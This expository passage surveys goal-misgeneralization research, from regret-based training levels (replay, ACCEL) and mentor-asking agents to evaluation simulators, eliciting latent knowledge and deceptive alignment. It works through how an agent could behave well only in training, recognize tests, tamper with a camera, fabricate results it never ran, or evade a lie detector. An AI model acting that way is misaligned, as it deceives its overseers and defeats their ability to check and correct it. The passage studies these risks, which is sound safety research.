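In a replay round, the program draws levels from the buffer, the agent plays them, and PPO updates the network. The program then revises the levels' regret estimates. The chance of replaying a level depends mainly on its rank by estimated regret. As *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains, it also depends on the age of the estimate, since an old estimate may no longer be accurate for an agent that has kept learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' runs averaged two generating rounds for every replay round.

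The method does not learn from the new levels. An earlier version did, but Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee. For returns between 0 and 1, if a share p of training uses the high-regret levels and the rest uses random ones, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − p) of the optimum. When p is one half, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Replay also gives the mouse more attempts at the same maze, which reweighting a counterexample cannot do. Each attempt is another chance to come across the cheese and learn from the reward.

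### Copying levels with small edits

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the second method, ACCEL, which adds a third kind of round. After each replay round, the program makes small random changes to the levels the agent has just played. The agent tries the edited levels without learning from them, and those with high estimated regret enter the buffer. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so one useful level can lead to many more.

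In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 edits to each level. For Cheese in the Corner, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make variants of a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one.

### Exact and estimated regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of getting that value, and in both they subtracted the agent's latest average return from it.

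The exact method solves each level to find the best return. In the cheese worlds, an algorithm finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best return is γ^(d−1). In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. This works only where someone can write such a solver, so the researchers treat it as a stand-in for estimators better than today's.

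The other method estimates regret from the highest return the agent has ever had in that level. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.999. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a true regret of about 0.99, but if it has never found the cheese there, its estimated regret is zero. If it once found the cheese after 50 steps, the estimate rises to about 0.95. The method therefore can't detect that the mouse is doing badly in a level until the mouse has reached the cheese there by luck.

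### How far the methods lowered the threshold

Both methods usually supplied distinguishing levels much more often than the underlying mix did, but the proportion still fell as α fell. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot these proportions but don't state them in the text. Both methods used the same number of training steps as standard training.

When α was 1 percent in Cheese in the Corner, standard training failed, but every combination of method and estimator produced agents that went for the cheese. Some combinations still worked at lower values of α. ACCEL with exact regret did best, working in all three worlds at every positive α the researchers tested, down to 0.001 percent. Replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest.

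At the lowest share, ACCEL's generator produced only about 16 distinguishing levels per run in the cheese worlds, assuming each of the 256 parallel games played one new level per generating round. Standard training had failed in the corner task with at least 15,600 distinguishing episodes.

Because ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, those 16 or so levels and their variants had it in at most 16 or so places away from the corner. Yet the trained agents did well on test levels with the cheese in many different places. The mouse apparently learned more from many attempts at variants of a few counterexamples than from single attempts at thousands of different ones.

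The extra rounds lengthened runs from about 40 minutes to 80 in the cheese worlds, and from 60 to 110 in Keys and Chests. The agent played about three times as many steps as in standard training, because each round of learning came with two rounds of play for scoring. Where play is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot, the total time or expense would be closer to three times that of standard training. Giving standard training the extra time instead would probably not close the gap, because even the much longer runs in Cheese on a Dish did not close it.

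### Where estimated regret fails

In Keys and Chests, standard training did better than ACCEL with estimated regret. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so a mouse seldom opens them all quickly by chance. The highest recorded return therefore stays low, and so does the estimated regret. Ordinary levels have ten chests, so a mouse with a key soon runs into one.

ACCEL suffered more from this than plain replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage. That makes sense, because a method that multiplies the highest-scoring levels also multiplies the errors in the scores. ACCEL succeeded in the same world when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the regret estimates rather than the selection method.

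### When the training mix has no distinguishing levels

Replay cannot help at α = 0, because the buffer never receives a distinguishing level. ACCEL can help if its edits create distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four kinds of edit. The percentages below follow from their edit rules for Cheese in the Corner at α = 1 percent, ignoring the small chance that randomly placed cheese lands in the corner.

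| Edit rule | Edited copy of a distinguishing level is still distinguishing | Edited ordinary level becomes distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Never move the cheese | 100% | 0% |
| Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of resetting the cheese | about 36% | about 0.7% |
| Always reset the cheese at the end | 1% | 1% |
| Always move the cheese to a random square | 100% | 100% |

Resetting the cheese means placing it at random with probability α and in the corner otherwise. Among the first three rules, agents did best when the cheese never moved and worst when the program always reset it. So being able to copy a distinguishing level mattered more than being able to make new ones at rate α.

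Only the last rule worked at α = 0, and it worked with both estimators. This result is limited because whoever wrote the edit rule had already decided that the cheese should move. The adversary didn't need to be told that the corner was a proxy, as long as it could vary the feature that revealed this.

### Why the lowest return is a bad guide

A simpler adversary would choose the levels where the agent's return is lowest, so it would not need to estimate the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

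In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, about 80 percent of the levels the adversary put in its buffer were impossible because walls cut off the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels from the generator. A mouse in such a maze never gets a reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

Maximizing worst-case return is also a flawed objective. If one maze is impossible, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so a mouse that stands still scores the same as one that finds the cheese in every solvable maze. Using regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in an impossible maze. The regret-based methods quickly removed such mazes from their buffers.

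### Newer ways of scoring levels

Several studies from 2026 try to improve the scores, though none appears to have tested them on an agent with a proxy goal. The most relevant is *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026). Its mazes contain a key and a locked door, but in most random mazes the agent can reach its target without using either. The few mazes that require the key are the hardest to learn. Two common regret estimates tend to miss them, because one depends on at least one attempt having a high return and the other rises when the agent does better than expected. Agents trained by replay with either estimate did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

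Mead and colleagues' own score is high if the critic predicted much more reward at one point in an attempt than at a later point. Replay with this score did best among the replay and editing methods they tested in 13 by 13 mazes, over eight runs. A method that builds the maze while the agent explores it did better still, especially in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train.

This score might suit goal misgeneralization, since a critic that has learned to value the corner should predict a reward as the mouse approaches it and lower its prediction when none comes. However, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels, so the score would still miss a maze where the mouse has never found the cheese.

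*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. A maze where the mouse finds the cheese one time in ten scores 0.09, and a maze it always or never solves scores zero. Learnability would not detect key hoarding in a mouse that still opens every chest in time, because a slow success counts as a success. Mead and colleagues also found that learnability worked poorly in their key mazes.

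*PACE* (2026) makes a trial update on a level and measures how much the agent's parameters change. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a graph from easier to harder and uses estimated regret to decide which branches need more training. Such a graph helps prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal only if some branch includes levels where the right and wrong goals call for different behavior. In Cheese in the Corner, if the branches only added walls, the cheese would stay in the corner in every level.

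### Learning from levels without rewards

All of these methods need a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, but the ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) agent in *CoinRun* does not. It keeps more than one hypothesis about what the reward is for.

The researchers first trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 time steps each, without reward information. ACE compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each function and picked the coin function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and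 maximized the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got a moved coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Standard training improves on moving right at random by 3.63 percentage points, and ACE with the human choice improves on it by 16.20. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

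ACE thus needed no rewarded counterexamples, but it still needed access to levels with moved coins. The evidence is also hard to check, because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper doesn't report the number of training runs. Nor does the paper compare ACE with an agent trained for the same 100,000 steps with the real reward, so we can't tell whether the remaining 28 percent of failures came from a poor hypothesis about the reward or from too little practice.

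### Asking an expert

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, didn't change how the agent was trained, but let it ask an expert for help after training. They used a standard CoinRun agent, and a second agent trained on moved coins served as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The researchers tested different rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels.

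At first, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. Using any of five measures of uncertainty to decide when to ask raised its return, even when it asked rarely, and no measure was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which flags images unlike those from training. It worked better than the uncertainty measures, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random moments also clearly beat the uncertainty measures, and did about as well as the detector. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, while the agent could still reach the coin easily.

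To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more programs on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. Both collected more coins than the expert did alone. The program that saw the raw image asked in 11.4 percent of time steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1 percent of time steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without one, usually near ledges.

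Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. But they took these features from the network's next-to-last layer, so earlier layers may have detected the coin. Hilton and colleagues found features that responded to coins in a different CoinRun agent.

Some theory supports asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study agents that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions when some mistakes are irreparable. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) show that an agent that asks for help can learn safely and effectively if it can also transfer knowledge between similar states. But an agent with a proxy goal may judge similarity badly. If its features ignore the coin, a level with a moved coin looks familiar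 until the agent reaches the wall.

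## Which proxy goals can no available training data rule out?

Training data can rule out a proxy goal only if it includes situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and the reward in those situations is correct. For some proxies, developers can't meet both conditions. The situations that expose the proxy may not arise until after deployment. In other cases, developers may easily produce those situations, but the people giving the reward may not know which behaviour to reward. The proxy may be to win those people's approval, which always earns the full reward. Or the agent may pursue the intended goal only while it believes it is still in training.

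### Situations that nobody can build in advance

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) mentions the extreme example of an agent that pursues the intended goal until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, then switches to another goal. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The agent could easily recognize them by multiplying them together, but no developer could put them in a training level. For this proxy, α is zero in every training set that anyone can build today, so selecting levels by regret can't help.

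Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a contrived goal, but long deployments can cause the same problem. Longer training episodes stopped Shah and colleagues' agents from collecting useless shields, but a developer who wants a system to run a factory for ten years can't first train it on thousands of ten-year episodes. A simulator could run the episodes faster, but then training would differ from deployment in other ways.

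### Situations that the overseer misjudges

Other situations are easy to produce but hard to judge. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. The proxy goal is to predict the engineer's label instead. The two goals differ when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, but the engineer will label that code correct and reward the agent for agreeing. Developers would know the right label if they had planted the bug themselves, so the problem is limited to bugs that nobody knows about.

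Suppose the agent earns 1 for each of the engineer's labels it matches, and 1 percent of the training code contains bugs that the engineer always misses. An agent that reports every bug averages 0.99, while one that predicts the engineer's labels averages 1. If the share of such code rises to 10 percent, the truthful agent's average falls to 0.90. Adding examples that distinguish the two goals therefore pushes the agent towards the proxy, whereas in the maze experiments it pushed the agent towards the cheese.

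Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. An evaluator's mistakes are "learnable" if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. If training includes learnable mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer mislabels a random tenth of the code, no agent can predict which labels are wrong, so truthful answers still earn the highest possible average reward. If the engineer labels the hardest pieces by coin toss, the reward for those pieces favours neither goal.

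Learnable mistakes are a form of goal misspecification, because the reward itself is higher for the wrong answer. Developers could avoid them by leaving every case they can't judge out of training, but they would then need the agent to generalize honestly to those cases.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking can't check.

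"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators in which an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Such a plan might involve tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. But to predict that video, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

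The researchers therefore add a "reporter", a second output that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions. People train it on cases they understand, such as when a weaker AI runs the vault and its tampering is obvious. This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer that a person who saw the video and the actions would believe.

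| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer people would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | "It is there" | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief took it and tampered clumsily with the camera | "It is gone" | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief took it and tampered undetectably | "It is gone" | "It is there" | "It is there" |

If people train the reporter only on cases like the first two, both kinds of reporter get the same scores. Adding cases like the last one would favour the human simulator. More cameras would let people judge more cases correctly, but Christiano and colleagues think this may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

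### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with separate kinds of node for chance events, the agent's decisions and its reward.

In the main example, an agent answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining (Y). Sunshine affects the measurements, so the agent can make a good guess at Y, but the reward can't depend directly on Y because nobody recorded it.

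The theorem relies on these definitions:

- A variable is observable at a decision if the decision-maker has direct access to it, and latent otherwise.
- An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent considers most likely, given what it observes.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations S if its policy is optimal in each of them.
- A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. It is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one.

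An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time and they make a mistake. But the researchers prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty wherever someone can check the answers.

Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. An "evaluation simulator" always answers E. The theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in the training situations S but some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

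The main step of the proof is short. Write o for what the agent observes. Because the evaluator is always right in training, in every situation in S

the most likely value of Y given o = the most likely value of E given o.

The goals "give the most likely true answer" and "match the evaluator" therefore have the same optimal policies throughout S, so the training environment is ambiguous between them. An indifferent strategy may produce an agent that always matches the evaluator. This agent is robustly capable on S, but it repeats any mistakes the evaluator makes outside S.

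For instance, suppose the rain gauge jams at zero after training. The agent learns about the fault, but the evaluator doesn't. On a warm, wet day, the evaluator sees a report of warm, dry weather and concludes that the sun was shining. An honest agent answers that the sun probably wasn't shining, while the evaluation simulator answers that it was, despite knowing about the fault.

Developers can't fix this by choosing better training questions. Both agents earn the reward when the evaluator judges a question correctly, and only the simulator earns it when the evaluator makes a predictable mistake.

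### What "with certainty" leaves open

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it gives no probability for the bad outcome. It would hold whether a strategy produced an evaluation simulator once in a billion runs or in every run.

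The proof also relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, that a strategy may produce any agent that is optimal in training. It shows that at least one such agent is bad, however carefully the developers choose their questions, so the strategy may produce a bad one. But the same assumption would allow an agent that is perfect in training and gives the same answer to every question afterwards. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, the proof gives no reason to expect one failure more than another.

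Real training algorithms also have biases, such as the one towards shape in Brown and Young's maze agents. If developers found that their network and algorithm reliably favoured honest agents, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply, even though the feedback still depended only on behaviour. The researchers' informal conclusion is therefore somewhat broader than the theorem.

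### Behaving well only during training

An agent might also learn what its developers want and do it only to avoid modification. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this deceptive alignment and proposes three necessary conditions:

- The agent has a goal that extends across updates to its network.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for achieving a particular objective, and it has some idea of what the objective is.
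- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

The paper illustrates the argument with a 3 by 3 grid. The intended goal is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B during training, the next update makes it seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows these rules will therefore behave perfectly until training ends.

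Hiding the end of training from the agent helps, but not completely. Suppose it can't tell the episodes apart and goes to B with probability p in each. It reaches B once if it gives itself away in training, and otherwise 3p times on average, so the expected total is

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)².

This is highest at p = 5/9 (about 0.56), slightly below the paper's 0.61. At that value, the agent gets through both training episodes undetected about 20 percent of the time.

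For such an agent, whether a level can distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one depends on what the agent believes. Moving the cheese accomplishes nothing if the agent recognizes the level as training. A useful level has to look like deployment to the agent but occur while developers can still correct it.

More diverse training might not help either. The paper argues that such training should eventually lead the agent to represent the intended goal in full, but that the agent could store that goal as a fact about the world without adopting it as its own. When the agent makes a mistake, the training update that follows could also make it better at avoiding detection instead of changing its goal.

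The authors call their analysis speculative. They don't know when training would produce a goal that extends across updates. Watching for chances to defect also leaves an agent less computation for its task, which could put it at a disadvantage in training.

### Do current models recognize tests?

Documents from the laboratories suggest that current language models often recognize tests, which meets part of the second condition. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) reports that models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities continued, before any safety training. The researchers do not know how behaviour that depends on this reasoning will carry over to deployment.

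Anthropic found that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this had only modest effects on behaviour. It also found that another model, Mythos 5, had significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always put it into words.

Recognizing a test is not evidence of a hidden goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model seemed to recognize a test without mentioning it and behaved well. In other cases, it seemed to think the environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. A deceptively aligned agent would have had strong reason to behave well in those cases.

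Good test results are less informative when a model can recognize that it is being tested. If a model with a hidden proxy goal would pass a test as reliably as one with the intended goal, a pass doesn't change the odds of which goal the model has. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research took this view of its own results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that often recognized evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability. METR (2026), another evaluator, noted that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less in tests, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

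### How many proxies are there?

Ruling out one proxy can leave others, just as moving the cheese around near the corner left the corner-area rule intact. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that developers would need a distinguishing situation for every wrong goal that training reaches more easily than the intended one. If shorter descriptions are easier to reach and the intended goal takes k bits to describe, up to

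2ᵏ − 1

wrong goals could be shorter. That is about a billion for k = 30, and the number doubles with each extra bit.

This doesn't mean that developers need a billion counterexamples, because one level can contradict many proxies at once. Suppose that each wrong goal fails in at least a share α of levels and that an ideal learner discards a goal as soon as it fails. The probability that any of N wrong goals survives n random levels is at most N(1 − α)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

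n = ln(N/δ) / α.

With a billion wrong goals, α at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the formula gives about 2,400 levels. For k = 60, it gives about 4,500. Real networks would need more. A bigger obstacle than the number of proxies is that the formula fails when α is zero for some proxy, as it is for an evaluation simulator if the evaluator is always right in training.

### Checking a model against new requirements

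*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) studies a related problem in learning theory. Its framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which studies how many examples a learner needs to do well on new ones with high probability. The paper uses "proxy" for a single requirement that captures part of what developers want, such as stopping at a stop sign. This section calls it a "requirement" because it is not a wrong goal.

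A requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a model h that violates as few requirements as possible, or in symbols to minimize

P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ],

where x comes from D and the requirements come from a larger population. A self-driving car can't make up for hitting obstacles by imitating human drivers more closely on empty roads, because going further below one threshold doesn't offset a violation elsewhere.

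Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not prove how many requirements a learner must see. They call this the principal question left open. They do prove how many new requirements developers need in order to check a finished model. In the simplest check, developers draw requirements at random, test the model on a few examples of each, and accept it only if it passes them all. They need

2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with ln 2 / (2γ²) examples of each,

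both rounded up. A model that violates more than a share ε of all requirements by more than γ then passes with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 600 requirements with 35 examples each.

The proof resembles the calculation for wrong goals. With that many examples, the test detects a violation larger than γ at least half the time. If more than a fraction ε of requirements have such violations, testing a random requirement detects one with probability at least ε/2. The model therefore passes the tests for n random requirements with probability at most (1 − ε/2)ⁿ.

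It is harder to measure how much worse a model does on the whole population of requirements than on its training requirements. When violations are scored by their squares, the number of new requirements needed grows with 1/ε² in the worst case, and the researchers prove that no method can improve on this rate. Their simplest estimator needs about 350,000 new requirements for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

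All these guarantees depend on the chosen population of requirements. That population can't cover a bug that nobody can recognize, and a model that behaves differently in tests could pass every check. The researchers also present a training method that, under strong assumptions, satisfies all the training requirements, but they don't show that it would satisfy new ones.

### Could inductive bias favour the intended goal?

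When the training data fit several goals, inductive bias may still favor the right one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to be honest, because the AI already understands what is going on and the reporter only has to translate. But a human simulator could be easier to learn if the AI's concepts are very different from ours.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favor honest reporters by rewarding answers that vary more with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores everything a person couldn't see. But a reporter could earn that reward without being more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

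Different kinds of simplicity can also favour different agents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests that a penalty on computing time would favour an agent that has adopted the intended goal over one that only pretends to. A penalty on description length might favour the deceptive agent, because it can look up parts of the intended goal in its surroundings instead of storing them all.

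### Does access to a model's internals help?

The impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so evidence from inside the model could help. In Anthropic's *System Card*, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it hadn't run anything. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text described the result as fabricated. The example is encouraging, but the transcripts examined were mostly ones that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how often the tool would catch a lie.

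Access to a model's internal computation is not enough to remove the ambiguity. The SmartVault reporter has this access, yet its training data fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. A lie detector trained only on cases that people can judge has the same problem. OpenAI's researchers also warn that a model trained against such a detector may learn to avoid detection. A more promising approach is to find the internal representation of a fact in another way, for example by editing a candidate representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

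### Could the agent stay uncertain?

An agent could keep every goal that fits its training instead of settling on one. It could then act normally where those goals agree and ask for help or hold back where they conflict. The prudent version of ACE, for example, kept both of its candidate rewards. A weather agent of this kind would notice the jammed rain gauge and report both its own estimate and what the evaluator would probably conclude.

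Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to stay uncertain about its goal, since committing to one goal earns the same reward. Asking a person helps only if that person knows the answer. An engineer who can't spot a bug will approve the code when asked, unless the agent can point to the faulty line. The agent can avoid that mistake by not acting, but if it does this whenever any goal that fits the training data disagrees, it may rarely act.
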